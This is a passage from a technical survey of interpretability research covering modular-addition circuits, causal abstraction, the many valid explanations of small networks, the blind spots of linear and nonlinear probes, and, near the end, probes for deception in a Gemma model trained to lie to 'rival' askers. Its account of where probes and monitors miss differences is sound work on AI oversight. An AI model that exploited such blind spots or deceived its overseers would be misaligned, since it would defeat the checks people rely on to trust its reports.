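This point lies inside the circle, on a line at half the desired angle. For 8 + 6 on the everyday clock, the point is at 210°, 0.87 from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, so the answer is again 2. For 1 + 1, the point is on the opposite side, at 30°, and doubling that angle also gives 60°. The points for all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the regions closest to these lines look like slices of pizza.

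To double the angle, the network doesn't need to multiply its inputs. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a layer of simple nonlinear neurons can compute absolute values. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor weakens the Pizza algorithm when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. On an ordinary clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so the average of each pair falls at the centre and the network can't distinguish their sums. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but with k = 1 the factor drops to about 0.03 when a and b differ by 29. The network compensates by adding the scores from several circles, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

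Zhong and colleagues used several measurements to compare the networks. Circularity measures how closely the embeddings follow cosine waves. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in each of the two input vectors. The responses should be the same if the network averages the vectors, but usually not if it multiplies them. Distance irrelevance is near 0 if the score of the correct answer depends strongly on a − b, and near 1 if it does not.

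| Measurement | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Circularity of the embeddings | about 99.8% | about 99.8% |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

The last row reports an intervention in which Zhong and colleagues removed everything from the embeddings except the six directions in which they vary most, which hold three circles. The Pizza network then made mistakes, but the Clock network did not. If an auditor probes only the predicted answer and the circularity of the embeddings, and ignores small differences in circularity, the two weight states are functional aliases, and removing circles is a separating future. The auditor could also have told them apart without intervening, by recording the scores as well as the answers.

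Zhong and colleagues produced networks that range from Pizza to Clock by adjusting how much of the learned attention to keep. They suggest that some networks in between use both algorithms, on different circles. Many networks use neither. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers.

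### Later claims that there is only one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more general algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is used to reconstruct a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets.

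Because 59 is prime, there are no smaller remainders to work with, and McCracken and colleagues find that the neurons use an approximate substitute. A neuron with frequency k is active for a group of sums that become neighbours when the numbers are rearranged in steps suited to k. Each frequency therefore favours some candidate answers, and the right answer is the one that scores well on every frequency. They prove that, in an idealised network with random frequencies, a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others. The networks they trained on many different moduli follow this pattern.

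They compare the situation to breadth-first search, which explores a set of connected points by visiting all neighbours of a point before moving further out. Two programmers can implement it with different data structures, and their machine code may look quite different. Similarly, one network may compute its features with a Clock circuit and another with a Pizza circuit. On this view, Zhong and colleagues correctly found two circuits but described the difference at a finer level than the level at which all the networks are alike.

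Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the circuits differ in this way. They took the two models that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention, grouping neurons by frequency. The Clock algorithm would arrange these inputs in a circle and the Pizza algorithm in a disc. Both models show a disc, and two dimensions account for more than 99% of the variation in each.

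Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that, under two conditions, the result is either the disc or a torus (the surface of a ring) and cannot be a circle. Each neuron's input must be the sum of one cosine wave in a and one in b, and the phases of these waves must follow certain symmetric distributions. They report that trained networks nearly always meet these conditions, and conclude that the Clock circuit does not occur naturally. A simpler network that receives the two embeddings side by side, instead of their sum, forms the torus. The researchers put the torus and the disc in one class because the disc is a projection of the torus.

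The two papers have the same leading authors, so they don't confirm each other independently. They also make different claims: one allows that two circuits can implement a common algorithm, while the other finds the same representation in both models. Under either claim, the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained still respond differently when they lose circles, as the table shows, and anyone who treats the networks as the same has to explain this difference.

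Both algorithms can be described in more detail. Zhong and colleagues listed a layer's output for every possible input, and so established that the layer doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that this treats the layer as a black box, and tries to explain how the layer doubles the angle.

### Causal abstraction

Much of the argument for the Clock and the Pizza rests on patterns that each algorithm should leave in the scores and gradients. *Causal abstraction* is a more general criterion for when a network runs an algorithm. It requires that changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding part of the network have the same effect.

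Let N(x; i) be the state of the network after input x and intervention i, and let A(x; j) be the state of the algorithm after the same input and intervention j. A map τ translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions. In simplified form, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(N(x; i)) = A(x; ω(i))

for every input and every intervention in a stated set, and if every state of the algorithm corresponds to at least one state of the network.

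One example task is to decide whether two comparisons, (x₁ = x₂) and (x₃ = x₄), have the same result. An algorithm can store the result of the left comparison in a variable L and the result of the right one in R, then check whether L and R agree. For the input (1, 2, 3, 3), L is false and R is true, so the output is "false". For the input (5, 5, 7, 8), L is true and R is false, so the output is again "false". Copying L from the second input into a run on the first makes L and R both true, which changes the output to "true".

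The researcher makes the same swap in the network by patching the part of the hidden layer that supposedly holds L. If the network's output also changes to "true", this is good evidence that the part does hold L, because the network could not have produced that output by repeating either of the original answers. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

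The variable L may be spread across several neurons, so researchers often look for an *alignment map*, an invertible function that re-expresses the hidden layer in new coordinates, some of which hold L. They swap those coordinates and translate the result back into activations. They train the map, which is usually linear and often a rotation, to maximize interchange-intervention accuracy.

### How many algorithms fit one small network

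In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such criteria single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to test every *circuit*, meaning any part of the network that connects inputs to output.

One paper reports finding 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. It then counts the ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations. The average circuit had 535.8 consistent readings, or about 45,500 across all the circuits. A circuit can have several readings because a neuron's activation can take more than two values. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.9 when exactly one of them is 1, and 1.8 when both are.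 A threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 makes the neuron an OR gate, and a threshold between 0.9 and 1.8 makes it an AND gate.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. XOR has many formulas. One is "A or B, but not both", which combines an OR gate with a NAND gate. Another is "A and not B, or B and not A". They tested these two and found both in the same network, with 159 placements in total. Every placement had an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%.

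When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. The circuit-search counts are low estimates because they tested only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components.

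A count like this somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because it treats the same formula in two different places as two explanations. However, the two XOR formulas involve different intermediate steps, and both passed the strictest available test. It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. The largest network that Méloux and colleagues examined told the digits 0 and 1 apart, and they could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

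### What an unrestricted map allows

Méloux and colleagues found many algorithms in one network while searching a limited set of placements. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task counts as a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof covers only interventions that swap in values from other inputs.

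The proof needs five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as finite pieces of text are. At every layer, different inputs must produce different hidden states, so the network never loses information about the input. For every layer and every possible output, some hidden state must lead to that output. The network must be large enough to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it must solve the task. Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for current networks but acknowledge exceptions, such as language models whose last layer can't produce every output.

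Under these assumptions, the map itself can perform the computation attributed to the network. The hidden state still identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can recover the input and calculate L from it. After a swap, the map can produce a hidden state that happens to lead to the required output. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence about how the network computes the answer.

The experiments also cover networks that do not solve the task, which the theorem does not. Sutter and colleagues tested randomly initialised language models from the Pythia family on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible nonlinear map, untrained models of every size they tried reached an interchange-intervention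 accuracy of about 100%. With a linear map, the largest model approached a perfect score only after full training.

The choice of map can also change where information seems to be. In a small network trained on the two-comparison task, linear maps find L and R easily in the early layers but much less well in the third. With nonlinear maps, this decline disappears. A researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the network had finished using L and R by the third layer, even though the information is still there.

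Researchers have no agreed way to decide how complicated a map may be. A linear map avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out. Testing the map on new kinds of examples helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy fell to a low level. The map had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general rule for reading the variable.

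### Comparing programs without naming them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks run the same program without first working out what that program is. They treat two descriptions of a program as equivalent if exactly the same networks could implement both. This avoids having to choose one correct description for each network, but nobody can list all the networks that implement a description, so they estimate equivalence.

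Their test, called *Congruity*, produces variants of each network by changing components that don't contribute to the task. It then asks whether each network's hidden activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. The measure of closeness is how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If the networks run the same program, the answer should be "yes" about half the time. If they run different programs, it should nearly always be "yes". With two comparisons in each of n rounds and s "yes" answers in total, the score is

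Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

In 20 rounds, 22 "yes" answers out of 40 would give a score of 0.9, and 39 would give 0.05.

Sun and Toneva checked the test on six transformers they built by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the transformers sort the list and two count. They made 100 variants of each, and all the networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same program and averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score therefore reflects how similar two programs are as well as whether they are the same.

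Nobody knows the right answer for trained models, so Sun and Toneva had to rely on earlier studies, which had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes use one circuit to complete sentences like the one about Juana, and Pythia models use another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Some pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva offer only a tentative explanation.

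They also prove bounds that relate the similarity of activations to the equivalence of programs. The bounds are informative only if a description constrains its implementations fairly tightly. If any alignment map is acceptable, almost any network implements almost any description, and one can infer nothing about the program from similar activations. Sutter and colleagues describe the same difficulty.

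The earlier results point to two weaknesses in the test. It requires knowing which components contribute to the task, but Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that do the same job. It also depends on comparing hidden activations. A linear measure can undo the change from h to Qh, but Braun and colleagues found that linear predictions between networks depend more on which type of solution each network has than on what it computes. Activations that reflect only the task are poor predictors of activations that also carry irrelevant information about the input. A low score may therefore reflect extra information in one network rather than a different program.

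### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Researchers disagree about whether it is a problem for one network to have many valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that searching for "the" algorithm in a network assumes there is only one, and that people feel they understand something only when a single coherent account fits. If two incompatible algorithms both meet the criteria for a valid explanation, a claim that the network uses one of them seems to reflect where the researcher chose to look.

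A pragmatic reply, which Méloux and colleagues also discuss, is that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics. The two describe a system with different quantities but make the same predictions, so nobody has to choose between them.

Those who want a unique explanation can add requirements. Preferring the simplest circuit did not leave a single explanation in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an algorithm. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts outside the proposed circuit, or to pass several different kinds of test. They also accept that a unique explanation may not be achievable.

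The pragmatic position is more useful to an auditor if "predicts" is read strictly. The nonlinear maps of Sutter and colleagues predicted almost every swap correctly until the names changed, so an explanation should have to predict the results of inputs and interventions unlike those used to find it. That would exclude many empty explanations without requiring a single correct one. If two explanations remain, the auditor can look for a future where their predictions differ and test it. If their predictions match for every future in U, choosing between them would not change any decision that depends on U.

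### When the difference matters to an overseer

Someone overseeing the network that adds modulo 59 can check all 3,481 sums. If they are all correct and the weights will never change, it makes no practical difference whether the network uses the Clock, the Pizza or a lookup table. This situation is rare. For a language model, the program is evidence about what the model will do in the many cases that nobody has tested. A network that had stored 3,000 of the sums and answered 0 to the rest would pass any test that used only those 3,000, and so would a network that had learned a general rule. A network could also follow the general rule except for one stored input, and its program would look almost the same as a correct network's.

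Which algorithm a model uses can also matter when developers train it further, remove parts of it or round its weights to save memory, because two models that give the same answers may react differently to these changes. The overseer may need to know more than the algorithm to predict how a model will react. The network with weights 1 and 4 and the network with weights 2 and 2 both multiply twice, but one is more sensitive to errors in its weights. Testing the change on a copy of the model is usually easier than working out which algorithm it uses.

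The program also matters when the overseer's tools depend on it. A probe or steering vector from one version of a model relies on that version's internal representation. A new version may give exactly the same answers with a different representation, and the old probe may then return meaningless readings. The overseer should therefore retest the probe on every new version, and retrain it if necessary, even if the two versions agree on every behavioural test.

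## What a probe reads and what the network uses

A probe can predict its labels well on the right version of a model and still be a poor predictor of what the model will do next. It measures only part of the activation state. The network may use the rest, or it may not use the part the probe measures.

For a state with two coordinates, a linear probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 returns the first coordinate as its score, so it returns 1 for both (1, 2) and (1, −2). Suppose the next layer computes max(0, second coordinate), a type of function many networks use in their neurons. It outputs 2 for (1, 2) and 0 for (1, −2). If that output affects what the network does, the two states are functional aliases relative to this probe.

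Besides missing information that the network uses, which leads to aliases, a probe can read information that the network does not use. This probe returns 1 for (1, 2) and 5 for (5, 2), but the next layer outputs 2 from both. If no later layer reads the first coordinate either, the difference cannot affect behaviour. Such false distinctions lead to wrong explanations of why the network behaves as it does.

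### Counting the unread directions

For several linear probes at one layer and position, one can write the weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W. Two states s and t then match on every probe exactly when

W(s − t) = 0.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) calls the set of all such differences the *probe-invisible subspace*. Its dimension is d − r, where d is the number of coordinates in the state and r is the number of independent rows in W. One hundred probes have at most 100 independent rows, so they leave at least 3,996 dimensions unread in a state with 4,096 coordinates, the width of Llama-3.1-8B. Reading every dimension would take 4,096 independent probes, and those would cover only one layer and one position.

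The 3,996 dimensions that the probes don't read leave room for aliases, but that number is little guide to how many exist. A difference in a random direction would have, on average, 100/4,096 of its squared length, or about 2.4%, in the directions that the probes read. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so well-chosen probes can capture a larger share of the differences between them. The network may also make no use of many unread directions.

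Adding a probe helps only if its direction differs enough from those of the existing probes. A second probe with w = (1, 0.01) is linearly independent of the first, but it scores the states (1, 2) and (1, −2) at 1.02 and 0.98, so they still match within a tolerance of 0.05. Lee and Kondor warn that such near-duplicates add little to what a set of probes can detect.

Lee and Kondor also measured the coverage of a real set of eight probes, which they trained on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for toxicity, sentiment and six categories of harm. The set left out other concepts, such as privacy violations, and only 1.4% of the direction of a privacy probe lay within the directions that the eight probes read. They then carried the privacy probe over to a smaller Qwen model by matching the two models' activations. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 when they matched the full activations, but only 0.68 when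 they matched just what the eight probes read. They attribute such better-than-chance results to correlations between the omitted concept and those in the set. The readings can therefore retain some information about an omitted concept, although most of it was lost here.

### Decodable but unused

Nothing in the training of a probe depends on whether later layers respond to the directions it finds.

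In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a truth probe's signal affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to judge them deceptively, and read the activation at layer 20 just before the model answered "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

To split its score into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few learned feature directions. With dᵢ for the direction of feature i and fᵢ for its activity,

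w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ).

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by alignment with the probe, measured as the size of w·dᵢ. They also ranked them by gradient, which is how much a small change in a feature would shift the model's output between "True" and "False". The top 200 features in the two rankings had 22 in common, against about 2.4 expected by chance. The researchers then removed 16 features at a time from the activation and counted the answers that changed.

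| Features removed (16 each) | Answers that changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the score, counting activity | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the best-aligned features changed the probe's score more than three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but it changed only half as many answers. One reason is that alignment doesn't depend on how active a feature is. A feature with w·d = 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while one with w·d = 0.3 and an activity of 5 adds 1.5. Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account when selecting the features in the first row of the table, and those features had the largest effect on both the score and the answers.

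The paper's title suggests more than the experiment establishes. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model uses information along that direction, or at least something in it affects the answers. The experiment does rule out identifying the important features from the probe's weights alone.

Tiwari and colleagues also point out that 86 of the 90 answers that changed in one test went from "True" to "False", and they take this consistency as a sign of causal control. However, the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so 12% of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of the "False" ones, a less striking contrast. Nearly all the evidence comes from one model and one layer.

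Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, found a much wider gap between what a probe reads and what a model answers. Their text descriptions of engineering sketches listed the lines, circles and other elements with their coordinates but omitted the constraints between them. A linear probe classified the relation between two elements using eight labels, such as "Parallel", "Tangent" and "NoConstraint". The model itself chose among the same labels by completing a line that began with "Constraint" and the names of the two elements.

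Liang and colleagues scored both the probes and the models' own answers with macro-F1, which combines false alarms and misses for each label and averages over the labels. Uniform guessing gives 0.125. On 2,000 held-out pairs for each of eight models, the probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725, and the models' answers between 0.028 and 0.344. The extreme case was Mistral-7B, where the probe scored 0.714 and the model scored 0.028, answering "Coincident" 99.8% of the time. Mistral-7B therefore nearly always gave the same answer for two pairs of elements even when their probe readings were quite different, which is the reverse of functional aliasing.

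The models score lower than the probes partly because they are biased toward certain labels. After correcting for this bias, their scores ranged from 0.142 to 0.380, still far below those of the probes. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-3B's score only from 0.089 to 0.138.

Much of what the probes read could be recovered without a trained language model. Gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for tables of numbers, scored 0.697 on the raw coordinates, about as well as the probes. Probes on networks with the same architecture but random weights scored between 0.475 and 0.546. The coordinates are in the prompt, and even an untrained network passes on much of its input. Pretraining still made the relations easier to read, raising probe scores by 0.174 to 0.220.

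"Unused" here means unused for this question in this format. Liang and colleagues trained three of the models further on only 400 examples, using LoRA, a method that trains a few additional weights. The models' scores rose from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699. The training may have changed the internal representation as well as how the models use it, so the result doesn't prove that the right information was already there in usable form. But it does matter to an auditor who includes further training in U, because a difference between activations that has no effect now may have one after training on a few hundred examples.

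Steering the untrained answers in a chosen direction was less successful. Steering towards "Parallel" produced that answer in at most 7.0% of cases at the greatest strength, and random directions did so in up to 8.2%. Liang and colleagues also patched clean activations into corrupted runs. Because they scored the probe's prediction rather than the model's answer, the patching shows what the probe depends on but doesn't establish what the model uses.

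### Used but not decodable by the probes tried

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) mostly found tasks where steering worked but a decoder could not read the answer from the model's activations. Nadaf had expected to find tasks where the decoder could read the answer but steering would fail.

The experiment used *function vectors*, which are steering vectors for a whole task, such as naming capitals. Nadaf computed each one by averaging the last-position activations over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average over 15 prompts without them. Adding the vector to a prompt without examples should make the model perform the task. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving 72 combinations, or cells.

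For each cell, Nadaf also tried to read the right answer from the unsteered activations. The first decoder was the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate layer. Its output counted as correct if the right token was among the ten with the highest scores. Nadaf set the success threshold at 10% accuracy for both steering and decoding.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
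|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeds | 58 cells | 3 cells |
| Logit lens fails | 10 cells | 1 cell |

One of the ten cells is the capitals task on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the vector at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the logit lens reached only 5.6% accuracy at its best layer. Another of the ten, naming the category of a thing on the same model, is doubtful because Nadaf reports an average steering accuracy of 8.5%, below the threshold.

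A second decoder, the tuned lens, rescales and shifts each coordinate before applying the output matrix. It brought one of the ten cells just above the threshold. A third decoder, a probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units, decoded the answer in that cell and four others. In the remaining five cells (of 72 in total), all three decoders failed, but steering worked with 46% to 90% accuracy.

These five cells are weaker evidence than they seem. Three of them concern the colours of objects, where the third decoder ranked the right colour in its top ten at least 82% of the time. Nadaf rejected this result because an identical probe trained on shuffled labels did at least as well. Ten guesses cover most common colours whatever the object is, so the test could hardly have detected the information even if it was there. In the other two cells, first letters on base Llama and synonyms on the instruction-tuned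 Mistral, the probe beat its shuffled counterpart by 0.02 and 0.01.

The decoders also tested only for the answer. A state can lack "Paris" and still contain what the model needs to compute it: "France" and an instruction to name the capital. Nadaf interprets function vectors as such instructions, partly because applying the output matrix to them mostly gives meaningless word fragments. If this is right, the decoders failed because the model had not yet computed the answer. A probe with the function vector as w would easily detect the steering.

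Nadaf then applied the logit lens to the steered activations. For colours on the instruction-tuned Mistral, its accuracy rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. For capitals on base Llama, it never exceeded 7.8%, so the lens did about equally badly with and without the vector, although the vector changed what the model wrote. This resembles a pair of functional aliases, but similar average accuracy does not mean that each steered state had the same readings as its unsteered counterpart. The low figure is also puzzling, because at the last layer the logit lens is practically the model's own prediction for the next token, and should find the capital if the model is about to write it. The scoring may explain some of the gap, since steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five tokens, while the lens had to find it in the first.

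Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) report a negative result in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* and list Nadaf's paper among its closest precedents. They took wrong solutions to mathematics problems and restarted the model several times from different points in each solution, to find the step after which it almost never recovered. They then trained a probe to locate this step from the activations. On held-out solutions from a model with 4 billion parameters, the probe came within two steps of the right place 46.3% of the time. A rule that always pointed to the same fraction of the solution's length did so 46.9% of the time, and none of the probe's ten training runs beat it.

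The activations probably contain a little information about the step that the length of the solution doesn't provide, though no single probe extracted it reliably. When Subhnil and colleagues averaged the predictions of five probes, the average beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings.

### Stronger probes and what they compute

When a linear probe fails, the obvious remedy is a non-linear one, and Lee and Kondor give a case where this works. A state encodes two signs, a and b, each +1 or −1, and the probe has to classify them as equal or unequal. The equal pairs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the unequal ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average to (0, 0), so any linear score has the same average for both, but the product ab is 1 for equal signs and −1 for unequal ones. In a 64-dimensional version of the task, a linear probe scored 0.501, which is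 chance, while a quadratic probe, which can multiply coordinates, scored 1.000.

The state in this example contains a and b separately, but not the result of comparing them. The quadratic probe does the comparison. Its perfect score shows that the state contains enough information to determine whether the signs are equal, but it doesn't show that the network has made the comparison.

The same problem arises with real text. A verb agrees with its subject when both are singular or both are plural. Lee and Kondor used linear probes' scores for the two words in the language model Pythia-410m. A linear combination of these scores detected agreement with an AUROC of 0.755, and a probe with a single product of two linear combinations reached 0.955. The activations clearly encode whether each word is singular or plural, but the result does not show whether the model compares the two.

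More capacity can also make a probe worse. A probe that could use every product of two scores reached only 0.872 on the agreement task, apparently because it fitted chance patterns in the training data. On a state with 4,096 coordinates, a full quadratic probe has 8,394,753 parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear one. With only a few thousand training examples, the quadratic probe could fit almost any labels.

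John Hewitt and Percy Liang's 2019 paper *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* introduced a well-known safeguard, which is to train the same type of probe on a *control task* as well as the real one. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary has a random label, so a probe can do well only by memorising labels. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 97% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control task would have a selectivity of only 7 points, and its high accuracy would be weak evidence about the network.

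Nadaf used a control of this kind, shuffled labels, which removed the false positives for colours and strengthened some of the positive results. For first letters on the instruction-tuned Gemma, the non-linear probe scored 0.912 and its shuffled-label control scored 0.346, while the logit lens reached only 8.1%.

High selectivity does not show whether the network or the probe did the computation. The agreement probe with a single product has too few parameters to memorise random labels for thousands of sentences, so it would be selective even though it compares the words itself. In the study of engineering sketches, selectivity was between 0.558 and 0.597, although the raw coordinates were enough to recover the relations. Liang and colleagues could tell how much pretraining had contributed only because they also ran the probes on untrained networks.

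Researchers therefore have to decide how complicated a probe may be, as they do with alignment maps. Lee and Kondor derive a partial answer from two requirements. The family of probes should have a limited number of adjustable coefficients, and stretching, rotating or shifting the activations should not change the family. The second requirement is there because networks with the same outputs can have activations that differ in these ways. They prove that only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet both requirements. Linear probes are degree 1 and quadratic probes are degree 2. The theorem does not determine which degree to choose, and the argument for the second requirement is exact only at the final layer.

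Non-linear probes also miss some differences between states. The quadratic probe x₁² + x₂² returns 5 for both (1, 2) and (1, −2), although the next layer computed 2 from the first state and 0 from the second. In general, the states with 4,096 coordinates that match on 100 smooth readings form a set with 3,996 dimensions. This is the same number of dimensions as with linear readings, but the set is curved.

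### What a probe result supports

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims about model internals, uses refusal as an example. If a probe on one layer predicts whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because something in an earlier layer could affect both these activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can also claim that the change has this effect on the prompts tested. The effect might not hold for a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's refusals, and other mechanisms may also contribute to refusal.

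A failed probe shows only that this type of probe, trained on these data, did not find the property at this place. Researchers can easily probe the wrong place. Subhnil and colleagues found that, for about half of their solutions, the position they had read for the final step was actually in an earlier step.

Even a successful reading depends on how the researcher trained the probe. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes on the same activations of an 8-billion-parameter model, one on whether the final answer was right and the other mainly on how often restarts succeeded. The researchers then paired solutions that had become unrecoverable partway through with solutions the model could still have rescued. The first probe scored the unrecoverable solution higher in 76% of pairs, and the second did so in 40%. The probes also differed in other parts of their design, so the training labels may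 not fully explain the gap. Probes can recover either ranking from the activations, so neither ranking is simply "what the model believes" about its solution.

Two states with different readings may still lead to the same behaviour, as most pairs of elements did with Mistral-7B. If two states have equal readings on a set of linear probes, the auditor knows only that any difference between them lies in the subspace the probes don't read. That difference may be large. For example, a probe that reads only the first coordinate gives the same reading for (1, 2), (1, −2) and (1, −2000).

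Joshi and colleagues compare this situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. An observer can't tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but can with a magnet. To conclude that two matching states will behave alike, an auditor needs some reason to think the later layers do not use the directions in which the states differ. For a single pair of states, the auditor can look for evidence of this by patching the difference into a run and checking whether the output changes.

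## When one probe reading has two possible meanings

Researchers usually name a probe after the labels in its training data. If the labels marked statements as true or false, researchers call it a truth probe and take its score as a measure of truth. The name may be wrong if another property matched those labels on every training example. The probe could then be measuring either property, and testing it on more examples where the two match would not reveal which.

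Jayabahu uses the term *perfect aliasing* when two labels agree on every example in the training data. The term is about what a probe's score means, whereas functional aliases are pairs of states. But an ambiguous probe can lead an auditor to confuse an honest state with a deceptive one.

### Four labels for one answer

In Jayabahu's access-flag game, the model should tell an ally the flag's true value and a rival the opposite. In the main version the model answers with a letter, using a code that changes every round. Suppose the flag is 1 and the code is L for 0 and K for 1. The model should then answer K to an ally and L to a rival. Each such round has four labels:

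| Label | What it records | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The flag's value | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The value the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | 0 if the prescribed letter comes first in the alphabet, 1 if it comes second | 0 | 1 |
| Actual answer | The value the model does report | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

The changing code separates the letter from the prescribed answer. If the model answered "0" or "1" directly, a probe for the prescribed answer might detect only which character the model was about to print.

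Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally rounds, perhaps because nobody has yet caught the model deceiving anyone. In every ally round, the true value and the prescribed answer are the same. A colleague who wanted a probe for the prescribed answer would therefore use the same activations and labels, and the same training algorithm would return the same w and b. Testing the probe on held-out ally rounds cannot show whether it tracks the true value or the prescribed answer, because the labels agree there too.

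### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

In rival rounds the two labels are always opposite. Take one rival round with the flag at 1 and another with the flag at 0. A truth probe ranks this pair correctly if the round with flag 1 has the higher score. A probe for the prescribed answer ranks it correctly if the round with flag 0 has the higher score, because the prescribed answer in that round is 1. The same scores cannot do both, and a tie counts as half a success for each. Averaging over all such pairs gives

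AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1.

A truth AUROC of 0.006 is therefore the same result as an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The two values sum to 1 because of how the examples are labeled, and would do so even for a probe with random weights. Jayabahu's measurements match this sum, within rounding error, in all 751 combinations of model and layer, but the match is useful only as a check on the code.

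### Training on allies alone or on both

Jayabahu rewarded a version of Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it gave false answers in every rival round. A truth probe trained on ally rounds, the *ally-fitted* probe, had an AUROC of 0.006 ± 0.005 on held-out rival rounds at the final layer (mean ± standard deviation over three training runs). This result could easily be taken to mean that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe.

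*Mixed fitting* trains the probe on ally and rival rounds together, with the flag's true value as the label in both. Because the true value and the prescribed answer disagree in about half the training examples, the probe can no longer fit both. On the same held-out activations, this probe had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs, so the flag's value was still linearly readable at the layer where the ally-fitted probe ranked the rounds backwards.

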